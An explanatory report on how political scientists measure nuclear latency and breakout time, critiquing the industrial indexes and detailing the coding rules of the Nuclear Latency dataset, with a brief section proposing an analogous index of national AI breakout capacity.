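# Measuring nuclear latency, and what a comparable index of national AI breakout capacity would need

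## What is nuclear latency, and why try to measure it?

Nuclear latency is the capacity of a state without nuclear weapons to build them quickly if it decided to. Ten states have built nuclear weapons. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count 32 states, including those ten, that have at some point had plants to make the fissile material a bomb needs. Japan is the standard example of a latent state today. It has no nuclear weapons, and there is little public evidence that it plans to build any, but Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, judge that it could probably develop them within months.

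In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2010) framed latency as how quickly a government could develop a nuclear weapon if it chose to, starting from the expertise and technology it already has. Speed matters because, as the former US non-proliferation official Christopher Ford (2024) points out in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, almost any reasonably sophisticated country could eventually build a bomb if it really wanted one.

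Several policy disputes depend on the answer to Sagan's question. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, but a member can withdraw on ninety days' notice. Whether ninety days is a safe margin depends on how close a state could get to a bomb in that time. Disarmament raises a similar problem, because a world without nuclear weapons would be fairly stable if the former nuclear powers needed five years to rearm, but much less so if they needed five days.

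### Fissile material and the plants that make it

A nuclear explosive needs a core of fissile material, which in this field usually means weapons-grade highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Neither occurs naturally in usable form. Mined uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can be used for a bomb's core. Isotopes are forms of the same element that differ only in their number of neutrons.

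Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. It is difficult and expensive because uranium's isotopes have nearly identical chemical and physical properties, so a plant has to separate them by their very small difference in mass. Gas centrifuges do this by spinning uranium hexafluoride, a gas, at high speed. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), enrichment is the main barrier to making a weapon from uranium.

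Reprocessing is part of the plutonium route. A reactor turns some of the uranium-238 in its fuel into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant then chemically extracts the plutonium from the spent fuel. Separating two elements is easier than separating two isotopes of one element. But spent fuel is intensely radioactive, so the plant needs heavy shielding and remote-handling equipment. Political scientists refer to enrichment and reprocessing facilities collectively as ENR plants.

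Both kinds of plant also have civilian uses. Most power reactors run on uranium with roughly 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and some countries recover plutonium from spent fuel for reuse. *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2021) lists seven activities in the cycle, from mining to reprocessing, and none of them by itself signals an intention to build weapons.

A bomb typically calls for uranium with about 90 percent uranium-235, while reactor fuel has about 4 percent. Leaving aside losses along the way, an enricher who has made reactor fuel has already removed more than four-fifths of the unwanted uranium-238. For every kilogram of uranium-235, natural uranium contains about 142 kilograms of uranium-238, reactor fuel contains about 24 kilograms, and bomb material contains about a tenth of a kilogram. The remaining enrichment is therefore easier and quicker,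 as the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?* explains, and operators can reconfigure a commercial enrichment plant to complete it.

A nuclear weapon requires only a small amount of fissile material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, assumes 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium for a first-generation weapon.

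Levite and Dalton list four things a state needs besides fissile material to have a usable weapon: a working warhead design, a missile or aircraft to carry it, a military organisation able to handle it, and a political strategy for holding the option open. Analysts still concentrate on fissile material because it is a bottleneck that outsiders can observe and count more easily than they can judge, say, the skill of a warhead design team. Levite and Dalton accept this reasoning but warn that focusing on material can produce very misleading assessments.

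### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state would take to acquire a forbidden capability after deciding to do so. In nuclear usage, it often covers only the time until the state has enough fissile material for one bomb.

Iran's case shows how much the choice of stopping point matters. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's enrichment capacity and its stock of enriched uranium so that, using its declared plants, it would have needed at least a year to make the material for one weapon. Jon Wolfsthal, a White House official at the time, later wrote that the year was meant to give other governments time to respond. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the deal's limits, which shortened the time it needed. By May 2025, shortly before Israeli and American air strikes on Iran, the US Defense Intelligence Agency put that time at "probably less than one week".

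Building a bomb would have taken Iran longer than a week. The Congressional Research Service, in *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), reports a 2022 State Department estimate that the other steps towards a weapon would take about a year. In 2023 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said they would take several months. For a state with large enrichment plants and a stock of partly enriched uranium, producing weapons-grade uranium, the hardest step towards a bomb, can therefore take the least time.

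The one-year figure was also based on the assumption that Iran would use its declared plants, which inspectors monitored. American officials long thought Iran was more likely to use secret plants. For these reasons, the Congressional Research Service concludes that breakout time does not accurately measure Iran's weapons capability, although negotiators found it a convenient yardstick.

### Capacity, intention and hedging

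Latency describes what a state could do and leaves open what its government wants. Participants at a 2014 workshop agreed on this, according to the organisers' summary by Joseph Pilat in *Exploring Nuclear Latency*. The historical record supports it. Of the 32 states that Whitlark and Mehta count, five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) never had a weapons programme. Another 17 had one at some point but did not become nuclear-armed states. Taiwan moved back and forth between pursuing energy and pursuing weapons.

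Hedging means keeping the option of a weapon open without a programme to build one. Wyn Bowen and Matthew Moran describe it as "latency with intent". *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) applies the phrase to Iran. According to that paper, Iran halted its covert weapons programme in 2003 and then worked mainly on enrichment, which kept a bomb within reach. A Dutch enrichment plant and an Iranian one can therefore contain similar machines but serve quite different policies.

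Researchers define nuclear latency differently. Levite and Dalton reserve "latency" for capabilities that a state accumulates without any plan for a weapons option. They use "hedging" where there is such a plan, and "threshold" for a state that could acquire at least one nuclear device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. Most quantitative work uses "latency" more broadly, to cover the capacity whatever the motive. This broader definition is also easier to code, because a researcher can usually establish that a plant exists, but the reasons for building it may be secret, disputed within the government, or different from one decade to the next. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argues that analysts have repeatedly got the reasons wrong, seeing a determination to build weapons where little or none existed. A dataset that included intention in its measure of capacity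 would reproduce those errors.

### Two rival expectations

Latency might deter attacks because a state under attack could respond by building the bomb. A government planning an attack would have to weigh that risk.

Latency might also provoke rivals, who can see the same plants and fear the arsenal that could follow. That gives them a reason to strike or impose sanctions before the state has a bomb to retaliate with.

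Both arguments could be true, either of different states or of the same state at different times. Finding out which effect dominates requires evidence from many cases, which was one of the main reasons researchers collected data on latency.

### What a usable dataset needs

A dataset has to start from a stated concept, because loosely worded claims about latency change as they are repeated. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said that by some estimates 40 countries or more had the know-how to produce nuclear weapons. He added that they would also need the fissile material. Sagan traced the remark through later documents. The Austrian government replaced "know-how" with "technical capability", and Greenpeace said that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons "in several months". Each version describes a different quantity and would yield a different list of states.

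Researchers cannot observe latency directly, because it concerns what would happen if a government made a decision that most governments never make. They have to rely on proxies, which are easily observed indicators that stand in for latency. An operating ENR plant is one possible proxy, and a country's steel output is another, much more distant one.

Coding rules specify how to record each indicator so that other people can reproduce the entries. They must settle borderline cases in advance, such as whether to count a half-built plant or a laboratory that separates a few grams of plutonium.

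Finally, the data must cover all states over time, including uneventful cases. Famous cases such as Iraq and Iran are largely famous because other states attacked or threatened them, so a dataset of only such cases would make latency look dangerous whatever its real effect. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach 2015) introduced the Nuclear Latency dataset, which aims for such coverage by listing ENR plants built worldwide from 1939 to 2012.

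A measure is *reliable* if different coders who apply the same rules to the same sources make the same entries, and *valid* if those entries track the concept it is meant to measure. A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, coders would agree almost perfectly on which countries produce steel, but steel production is a poor measure of which countries could soon build a bomb.

An invented dataset covers three states, A, B and C, in 2001 and 2002. State A opens an enrichment plant at the start of 2002, and the others have none. Each row in such datasets is usually a *country-year*, one state in one year, so there are six rows. If the rule is "enter 1 if the state operates an ENR plant in that year, otherwise 0", A gets a 1 for 2002 and the other five rows get a 0. If A's plant had only run a brief test in December, one coder might enter 1 and another 0. That is a problem of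 reliability, and a clearer definition of "operates" would fix it. If everyone agreed on the 1 but the plant was so small that it would need thirty years to make enough material for a bomb, the code would be reliable but of doubtful validity as a measure of how *quickly* A could arm.

Country-years are less suited to studying attacks, which involve two states in different roles. For that purpose researchers use the *directed dyad-year*, an ordered pair of states in one year, with one as the possible challenger and the other as the possible target. Three states form six ordered pairs. The outcome is often a *militarized dispute*, an episode in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. If B threatened A in 2002 and nothing else happened, the rows for that year would be these:

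| Possible challenger | Possible target | Target operates an ENR plant | Militarized dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0 | 0 |
| A | C | 0 | 0 |
| B | A | 1 | 1 |
| B | C | 0 | 0 |
| C | A | 1 | 0 |
| C | B | 0 | 0 |

One of the two rows with a latent target has a dispute, and none of the other four does. With so few rows, the difference could easily be chance, or B and A might have been enemies long before the plant opened. Real studies compare far more rows and try to adjust for differences such as earlier hostility. Because *n* states form *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, 195 countries produce 37,830 rows for a single year. That number can overstate how much evidence there is, because the 194 rows a year with A as their target all repeat the same judgement about A's plant, and one doubtful entry would affect them all.

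### The same question about AI

Sagan's question has a close counterpart in artificial intelligence. Suppose states agreed to limit AI development, for instance by banning the training of models above a certain size. The agreement's value to each member would depend on how fast the others could break out of it. If a violator needed two years to produce a forbidden system, the other members could discover the violation and respond. The one-year margin in the Iran deal was meant to allow for this. If the violator needed two weeks, cautious governments might refuse to sign or keep their own projects ready. *AI breakout capacity* is how quickly a state could produce an AI system that an agreement forbids, starting from what it already has.

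Each member would also have to compare its own position with everyone else's. Ford points to an early version of this idea in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan for international control of atomic energy. Its drafters did not expect guards to stop a country from seizing the nuclear plants on its own soil. They relied instead on other countries having similar plants, so that a seizure need not put those countries at a disadvantage. An AI agreement could rely on a similar balance only if its members could judge one another's capacity by a common measure.

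The ingredients of that capacity are different. An *accelerator* is a chip specialised for training and running AI models. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are available for anyone to download and run. A state's stock of accelerators limits how fast it can carry out a given amount of training compute, while an open-weight model may let it skip some of the training. Counting only chips would therefore leave out the models a state could start from, much as counting only centrifuges leaves out the uranium it has already enriched.

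## Why did the first indexes rank Trinidad above North Korea?

The first political scientists to measure latency across many countries recorded whether a country produced steel, acid, cars and a few other goods, and inferred from this whether it could support a weapons programme. They did not count enrichment or reprocessing plants. On one of their indexes, Trinidad and Tobago scored higher in 2001 than North Korea, which tested a nuclear weapon five years later.

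### How the indexes work

Stephen Meyer built the first of these indexes for *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* (1984). Meyer listed what a simple, low-technology weapons programme would need, such as uranium, nitric acid, electricity and metallurgists, and then looked for evidence that a country had each one. This was fairly easy for materials, but statistical yearbooks don't list the number of explosives experts, so Meyer needed proxies for skilled people. A country counted as having nuclear engineers if it had run a research reactor, a small reactor for experiments and training, for three years. It counted as having electronics and explosives specialists if it manufactured cars, or if it assembled cars and also made radios and televisions.

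The list had ten components, and by this test 34 states had the latent capability to build nuclear weapons in 1982. In the 1990s Richard Stoll updated the data to 1992 for 68 countries. Jo and Gartzke used a shorter index of seven components in a 2007 article on why states start weapons programmes. That index, described in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (Jo and Gartzke, 2006), covers 192 countries up to 2002, or 8,278 country-years.

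The table follows Sagan's comparison of the rules.

| What a programme needs | Evidence in Meyer's and Stoll's indexes | Evidence in the 2007 index |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Known deposits (Meyer); assumed available to all (Stoll) | Known deposits, or uranium already produced |
| Metallurgists | Crude steel production | Crude steel or aluminium production |
| Chemical engineers | Nitric or sulfuric acid production | Same |
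| Nitric acid | Nitric or sulfuric acid production, and nitrogen fertiliser production | Same |
| Nuclear engineers, physicists and chemists | Three years of running a research reactor | Same |
| Electronics and explosives specialists | Car manufacture, or car assembly plus radio or television manufacture | Car manufacture or assembly, plus radio or television manufacture |
| Electricity | 200 megawatts of capacity | 200 megawatts, or output equivalent to 50,000 tonnes of oil |
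| Mining | Some of the labour force in mining | Dropped |
| Steel | Crude steel production | Dropped |
| Construction workers | Steel and cement production | Dropped |

Jo and Gartzke code each of the seven components 1 or 0 and add them up to get a score from 0 to 7. They chose this over measuring quantities because they saw no clear way to decide how much steel or acid was enough. They published two versions of the total. A country that has met a rule and then stops production loses the point in one version but keeps it in the other, on the assumption that the technology and materials survive.

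Jo and Gartzke cut the list from ten components to seven, leaving out three because they were "too easily available to be thresholds". This made little difference, as their scores have a correlation of 0.987 with scores based on all ten. One reason is that Meyer's list counted some industries more than once. Crude steel production was the evidence for both metallurgists and steel, and half of the evidence for construction workers. The high correlation is only weak evidence that either index is valid, because both rely on the same kinds of production figures and would share any errors in them.

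### One rule about uranium

Meyer required a country to have known uranium deposits. Stoll assumed that from 1970 any country could obtain uranium on the world market, so every country met this requirement. Stoll found 48 capable states in 1992, compared with the 34 Meyer found in 1982.

Stoll described all ten criteria as necessary, so the rule for any one of them could decide a country's status. A country that had everything on the list except uranium would not be capable under Meyer's rule but would be under Stoll's. Industry also grew in many countries during those ten years, so the two totals alone cannot show how many of the 14 extra states came from the new rule. Sagan calls the rule change significant but hidden. A reader who missed it could mistake the whole increase for a real spread of nuclear capability.

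Uranium is traded on a world market, but members of the NPT may export it to states without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards, which are inspections and accounting to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. Natural uranium also needs extensive processing before it can be used in a bomb. Under the 2007 index's rule, which is stricter than Stoll's, a country without deposits passes only if it has already acquired uranium for a reactor.

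### Scoring three countries in 2001

Sagan lists the components that several countries lacked in the 2007 index's data for 2001. Giving each country a 1 for everything else produces these scores:

| Component | Trinidad and Tobago | North Korea | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Metallurgists | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chemical engineers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nitric acid | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear engineers | 0 | 1 | 1 |
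| Electronics and explosives specialists | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Electricity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **5** | **4** | **5** |

Trinidad lacked two components and North Korea lacked three, so Trinidad scored 5 and North Korea 4. But Trinidad lacked uranium and research reactor experience, the only two components that are specifically nuclear. In a simple sum, a country loses as many points for having no reactor as for having no car or radio industry. North Korea had already separated plutonium from the fuel of its Yongbyon reactor and was a major exporter of long-range missiles.

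Some of North Korea's zeros are hard to believe. Reprocessing normally starts by dissolving spent fuel in nitric acid, so a country that had separated plutonium must have had some acid and chemists who could work with it. Jo and Gartzke took their acid figures from the United Nations *Statistical Yearbook*, which depends heavily on what governments report. North Korea publishes very few economic statistics, so a zero may mean only that nobody reported any production. Because acid production appears in two of the rules, one missing figure can lower a country's score by two points.

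South Africa lost the same two points. It had built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s and dismantled them in the 1990s, and in 2002 it still held 450 to 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium under IAEA safeguards. The IAEA's figure for a first-generation weapon is 25 kilograms, so that would be enough for 18 to 24 bombs if all of it were weapons-grade. South Africa still tied with Trinidad and scored lower than Egypt, whose nuclear programme consisted of two research reactors.

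Other countries scored too high. Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela all had the highest possible score in 2001. Each had a research reactor, but none had a nuclear power plant or the capacity to make fissile material.

None of the seven components records whether a country can enrich uranium or separate plutonium, so no change in their weights would solve the problem. If only uranium and reactor experience counted, for example, North Korea would score 2 and Trinidad 0, but Colombia would also score 2.

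### Self-sufficiency and speed

Sagan argues that these indexes confuse latency with *nuclear self-sufficiency*. Self-sufficiency is how far a country's long-term weapons programme could get without foreign materials or help, while latency is how soon the country could have a bomb. Steel mills and chemical works matter a good deal to a government that has to build everything itself, but they have much less effect on latency, which depends mainly on whether the country already has fissile material or a plant to make it.

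Stoll's own definition is much closer to self-sufficiency. Stoll counted a country as having latent capacity when it had the technical, industrial, material and financial resources for a "wholly indigenous" programme. Its government would still have to decide to develop the facilities a weapon requires. Stoll acknowledged this step, but building those facilities can take years, and a measure of speed must include that time.

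Counting access to fissile material gives a much shorter list. In *Swords from Plowshares* (1977), a team led by Albert Wohlstetter found nine states that had no nuclear weapons but had full access to the material for one. Meyer's total five years later was 34. The main difference is in what the two studies counted, since countries did not change that much in five years.

Complete self-sufficiency is also an odd standard, because no country has built nuclear weapons without outside help. Sagan points out that even the American and Soviet programmes benefited from German scientists, scientists from allied countries or spies. A government that lacks one of the industries on Meyer's list may be able to import the product or hire the experts, and it may build a weapon sooner than a better-equipped country that has never built an enrichment plant.

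A similar confusion affected public debate. In *Verification and diplomacy, used in conjunction, can be effective*, ElBaradei (2004) attached a condition about fissile material to his remark about 40 countries. The next day, The Seattle Times dropped the condition from its headline, *U.N. official says 40 nations capable of making nukes* (2004), although the article correctly quoted the word "know-how" further down.

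Several writers similarly misread ElBaradei's 2006 warning about "virtual nuclear weapon States", in which he spoke of 20 or 30 more countries that could build weapons in a very short time. As Sagan notes, he was warning about a future in which more countries had their own enrichment or reprocessing plants. The writers quoted the figure as a count of countries that could already build weapons. An industrial index with 48 capable states probably made such figures look more plausible than they were.

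### The argument over the Non-Proliferation Treaty

High counts of capable states also supported a pessimistic view of the NPT and export controls. The political scientist Jacques Hymans used Stoll's data to argue that there was a "yawning gap" between the number of states that could build nuclear weapons and the number that had. If dozens of states already had the means, their restraint must have come from what their leaders wanted, and limits on the supply of nuclear technology could achieve little. Hymans did not want to abandon the treaty, but thought tightening supply controls further might even weaken it by causing resentment.

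In their 2007 article, Jo and Gartzke found that countries with more latent production capability were more likely to start weapons programmes. They concluded that the spread of technology outweighed the NPT's restraining effect, and that opponents of proliferation were too enthusiastic about the treaty.

Sagan rejects the premise that dozens of countries had become able to build nuclear weapons quickly. Most of the countries on Stoll's list could not make fissile material. At least by 2010, the NPT had not enabled dozens of non-nuclear states to arm themselves easily and quickly.

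Sagan also criticises how the 2007 article measured the spread of nuclear knowledge. Jo and Gartzke had no direct data on this, so they used the logarithm of the number of years since 1938:

diffusion = ln(year − 1938)

For 1970, when the NPT came into force, this gives ln(32), or about 3.47. For 2001 it gives ln(63), or about 4.14. Every country has the same value in a given year, and the value rises every year. It would rise just as much if export controls had stopped all transfers of nuclear technology. A statistical model that includes this variable may show that something changed steadily over time, but it cannot show whether that was the spread of bomb-making knowledge or something else, such as growing trade or a change in the international climate. In Sagan's view, the variable therefore cannot support the claim that the treaty may have sped up the spread of nuclear technology.

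This critique removes an important reason for thinking that the NPT had failed, but it does not show that the treaty worked. ENR plants are expensive and difficult to build, so many governments might have gone without them even if there had been no treaty. On a related question, Sagan's *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2011), a review of the research, concludes that scholars still lacked robust knowledge of how civilian nuclear power programmes relate to the acquisition of weapons.

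### What the indexes can still do

The industrial indexes are easier to defend as measures of a country's general capacity. The 2007 version covers almost every country over more than sixty years, mostly from public statistics, so other researchers can check the entries. It also distinguishes between countries that have no enrichment or reprocessing plants. Later researchers used lists of such plants instead, and on those lists a country with a research reactor and a large chemical industry scores zero, the same as a country with neither.

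The choice of indicators also depends on what researchers want to predict. *Datasets*, Gartzke's data page, describes the combined score as suitable for forecasting proliferation, and the 2007 article asked which states start weapons programmes. An enrichment plant would be an awkward predictor of that decision, because some governments built theirs as a result of it. Steel and electricity production usually begin long before any such decision, and for unrelated reasons. Jo and Gartzke also report that constructing the index in other ways did not substantively change their results. A few badly placed countries may have little effect on an average over thousands of country-years, even though they make the index useless for ranking those countries.

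Perhaps the best use of an industrial index is as a *control variable*, something a researcher holds constant to isolate the effect of something else. Suppose states with ENR plants are involved in fewer militarized disputes. These states also tend to be more industrialised than average, and their industrial strength might itself discourage attacks. A researcher could at least partly separate the two explanations by comparing states with and without plants that have similar industrial scores.

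Leaving out such a control can produce a false finding. In 2009 Matthew Kroenig reported that states were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received sensitive nuclear assistance from other countries. *Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation*, by Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler, overturned this result by reanalysing the evidence with more comprehensive indicators of state capacity, including a standard composite index of national power.

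Later researchers have kept some of the industrial indicators. The ν-CLEAR dataset, from Smith and Spaniel's *Introducing ν-CLEAR* (2018), includes codes for uranium, metallurgy, chemicals, nitric acid, electricity and nuclear engineering. These codes are probably least reliable for closed countries that publish few statistics, such as North Korea, the most recent country to build nuclear weapons.

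## What does the Nuclear Latency dataset record, and by what rules?

The Nuclear Latency (NL) dataset lists enrichment and reprocessing plants, which the industrial indexes left out. Fuhrmann and Tkach gave each plant its own row, with its dates, size, technology and purpose. The file has no column for whether a country is latent, so researchers have to work that out from the plants, and the answer depends on which plants they count.

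Even the loosest way of counting avoids the oddest results of the earlier indexes. It leaves out Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela, which had top scores on Jo and Gartzke's index, and includes North Korea.

### Finding the plants

Fuhrmann and Tkach first narrowed the search to countries that had run at least one research reactor, reasoning that any other country was extremely unlikely to build an ENR plant. Sixty-nine countries met this easy criterion, including Jamaica but not Trinidad and Tobago. The dataset would miss any ENR plant built by a country that had never run a research reactor.

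They then made a coding sheet for each of the 69 countries to record the facts about each plant and the sources for them, and searched the public record one country at a time. They used trade journals such as *Nuclear Fuel* and *Nucleonics Week*, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and the IAEA's directory of fuel cycle plants. The IAEA describes the directory as covering civilian facilities, mainly commercial ones, along with some pilot and laboratory plants, so it was least useful for the plants most relevant to weapons.

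The coders included a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed that it existed, and for most plants they found five or more. They recorded a country as having no plants only if at least five sources indicated that it had never pursued enrichment or reprocessing, because a failure to find plants might only mean that nobody had reported them. Thirty-eight countries met that test, and the other 31 had at least one plant.

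The five-source rule is probably less effective at preventing oversights than the two-source rule is at keeping out rumours. Fuhrmann and Tkach specify independent sources only for entering a plant, so five reports that a government has no interest in reprocessing could all come from the same official statement. They accept that the dataset may omit some secret plants, most likely recent ones, and mention Iran as a possible case.

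### What counts as one plant

The dataset counts each combination of site and technology as a separate plant. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, has two rows because one plant there enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers, and another separated the isotopes electromagnetically. Russia's Siberian Chemical Combine also has two rows, because its operators switched from gaseous diffusion to centrifuges in the early 1970s.

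The dataset also adds a row when work moves to a new site. In the early 2000s, Iran moved its enrichment work from the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran to Natanz, and each site has its own row. The move added a plant to Iran's total without giving it two places to enrich uranium at once, so the number of plants a country has ever built can overstate what it could do at any one time.

The dataset includes a plant once construction starts, even if it never opens. Fuhrmann and Tkach report that most of the plants were eventually finished, but counting rows will still include some that never processed any material, so it is safer to use the operating dates.

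### What the coders recorded about each plant

The date columns give the years when construction began and ended and when the plant opened and closed. Two more columns cover plants that closed and later reopened.

Fuhrmann and Tkach classified plants by size using the IAEA's three categories. A laboratory plant tests whether a process can be used, a pilot plant is the forerunner of an industrial one, and a commercial plant works on an industrial scale. Laboratory plants make up 40 percent of the total, and pilot and commercial plants 30 percent each. These categories describe stages in developing a process, so they are only a rough guide to output. The dataset does not record how many kilograms of fissile material a plant could make in a year.

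Even small plants can cause alarm. In the late 1970s Italy sold Iraq a laboratory-scale reprocessing facility, and officials in the United States and elsewhere worried that it would let Saddam Hussein make nuclear weapons.

The technology column separates reprocessing from enrichment and gives the enrichment method, such as centrifuges or lasers. Researchers can therefore analyze the plutonium and uranium routes separately, although most studies of latency combine them.

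The coders classed a plant as military if a source explicitly linked it to a weapons programme, if it made or was meant to make material for bombs, or if the armed forces helped build or run it. About 60 percent of the plants counted as military, and Russia and the United States built nearly 40 percent of those. Twenty-two of the 31 countries built at least one military plant.

Japan built no military plants by this definition. Fuhrmann and Tkach think it may have developed its plants partly to keep open the option of building a bomb, but they reserved the military code for plants with a more direct link to weapons. The code therefore does not separate countries that were hedging from countries with no interest in a bomb. It also misses some countries that did have weapons programmes. Whitlark and Mehta count 27 latent states that had such a programme at some point, five more than the number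 with a military plant.

A plant counts as covert if its builders initially kept it secret from the international community. Twenty-one of the 31 countries built at least one covert plant, and Fuhrmann and Tkach say all 21 arguably had a dedicated weapons programme. Plants with only civilian uses, such as those in the Netherlands, have usually been public from the start.

The safeguards columns distinguish IAEA safeguards from those of two regional bodies, one European and one run jointly by Brazil and Argentina. At the end of 2012, about half of all the plants were under international safeguards. A plant marked "yes" for IAEA safeguards is on the agency's list, but inspectors may not visit it. The IAEA does not usually inspect American enrichment and reprocessing plants on site, partly because its budget is limited.

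The dataset codes a plant as having foreign assistance if another state approved the transfer of important components or technology. Sales by a private firm without government approval do not count, and neither do supplies of uranium. Seventy plants in 27 countries had foreign assistance. Fuhrmann and Tkach count the centrifuge components that Iran received through the network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan as foreign assistance, so their coding depends on a judgement about how far Pakistan's government approved of Khan's dealings. A separate column marks the 20 plants with owners in more than one country. Sixteen are in Europe or belong to Urenco, an enrichment company with British, Dutch and German owners.

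The dataset does not record dates for military use, secrecy or safeguards. Some plants moved between military and civilian work, but a single code cannot show when. A plant that started in secret also keeps its covert code after its discovery, so researchers cannot tell from the file what rival governments knew in a particular year. This is a serious gap for anyone studying deterrence, because a plant can deter only governments that know about it.

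### Argentina's four rows

Version 1.2 of the dataset, whose codebook dates from December 2015, has four rows for Argentina. Two cover reprocessing at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires, and two cover enrichment at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia.

| | Ezeiza | Ezeiza II | Pilcaniyeu, earlier entry | Pilcaniyeu, later entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Reprocessing | Reprocessing | Gaseous diffusion | Gaseous diffusion |
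| Size | Laboratory | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot |
| Construction | 1968 | 1978–1990 | 1979–1987 | Began in 2000 |
| Operation | 1968–1973 | No dates | 1987–1994 | No dates |
| Covert | No | No | Yes | No |
| Military | No, but ambiguous | No | Yes | No |
| IAEA safeguards | No | No | No | Yes |
| Foreign assistance | No, but ambiguous | No, but ambiguous | No, but ambiguous | No, but ambiguous |

The earlier Pilcaniyeu entry describes a secret military enrichment plant that took eight years to build and then ran for about seven. The Ezeiza II entry has construction dates spanning twelve years but no operating dates, so the plant is included in the total but not in any count of operating plants.

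The coders flagged ambiguous judgements about military purpose and foreign assistance in separate columns, so anyone reanalysing the data can reverse the doubtful codes and check whether a result holds. All four of Argentina's entries for foreign assistance are coded "no" but flagged as ambiguous, so researchers studying how nuclear technology spreads might well want to run their analysis with both codings.

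Pilcaniyeu has two rows, although the site and technology are the same in both. The general rule does not clearly require two rows, since the file has columns for a second period of operation, and another coder could reasonably have entered one plant with two phases. The coders seem to have treated the construction that began in 2000 as a new plant, perhaps because the earlier one had closed six years before.

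The date columns in version 1.2 contain the numbers 7777 and 9999 where there is no ordinary year to enter, and software will treat these as real years unless the user removes them. The way a researcher handles missing dates can also change a country's total. Algeria's only plant has an opening year of 1992 and no closing year, so Algeria has 21 years of latency if the researcher assumes the plant was still running in 2012, and none if the researcher drops the plant because a date is missing.

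### Totals and trends

Fuhrmann and Tkach's article counts 241 plants built between 1939 and 2012. Version 1.2 of the dataset has 253 rows, so percentages calculated from the file may differ slightly from those in the article. Wolfram Research's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (2016) is a public copy with the same 253 rows. Its description wrongly calls all of them plants capable of enrichment, when many are reprocessing plants.

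The number of plants in operation rose throughout the Cold War and peaked in 1987, when 22 countries were running 99 of them. It fell sharply after the Soviet Union collapsed, as Russia and the United States dismantled much of their weapons infrastructure. The number of countries with plants has stayed fairly constant since the early 1970s.

The worldwide number of plants is therefore a misleading measure of latency in the 1990s. It dropped steeply, but much of the drop took place in two countries that already had thousands of nuclear weapons and so were not latent. The drop is very little evidence of how quickly any unarmed state could have built a bomb.

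Plants are also unevenly distributed among countries. China, France, India, Iran, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each built ten or more, and Iran is the only one of the seven without nuclear weapons. Half of the 31 countries built five or fewer, and six built only one. Fuhrmann and Tkach warn that a country's number of plants does not always match its capacity, since one large plant can produce more fissile material than several small ones.

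### From plants to country-years

Researchers turn the list into country-year codes by deciding which plants qualify and entering a 1 for each year a country had at least one such plant operating. They also have to remove states that already have nuclear weapons. When Fuhrmann and Tkach used the data to study military disputes, they counted any operating plant, however small, and coded a state as 0 from the first year it had an arsenal.

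This last step explains why the well-known figure of 31 is not the number of latent states at any one time. That figure counts every country that built a plant over more than seventy years. Ten of those countries later acquired nuclear weapons, and others closed their plants long ago.

Argentina never built a bomb, so its code depends only on the choice of plants. Four possible rules produce the following codes from the operating dates in version 1.2:

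| Years | Any plant operating | Pilot or commercial plant operating | Commercial plant operating | Has ever operated a plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1973 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1974–1986 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1987–1994 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1995–2012 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Latent years** | **14** | **8** | **0** | **45** |

Argentina is hardest to classify from 1974 to 1986, when it had no plant in operation. It had already run a reprocessing laboratory for six years, and from 1979 it was secretly building an enrichment plant. Any rule based on current operation would still rate it as far from a bomb as a country that had never handled plutonium. A rule that counts any country that has ever operated a plant would cover those years, on the reasonable assumption that the engineers remembered what they had learned. Jo and Gartzke made a similar assumption in one version of their index. But the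 same rule also counts Argentina as latent in 2012, eighteen years after its last recorded operation, with no allowance for retired staff or decayed equipment.

### Where to set the threshold

Raising the minimum plant size quickly shortens the list of latent states. The first five countries in the file alphabetically, Algeria, Argentina, Australia, Belgium and Brazil, all qualify if any plant is enough. Algeria and Australia built only laboratory plants, so they drop out if the rule requires at least a pilot plant. Argentina and Belgium built nothing larger than a pilot plant, so only Brazil remains if the rule requires a commercial plant.

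The strictest rule, which counts only commercial plants, is not a good measure of latency because it can class a country as unable to build a bomb until it has built one. The case for the rule is that a commercial plant can generally make the most fissile material, but Israel and North Korea both made enough for nuclear weapons without one.

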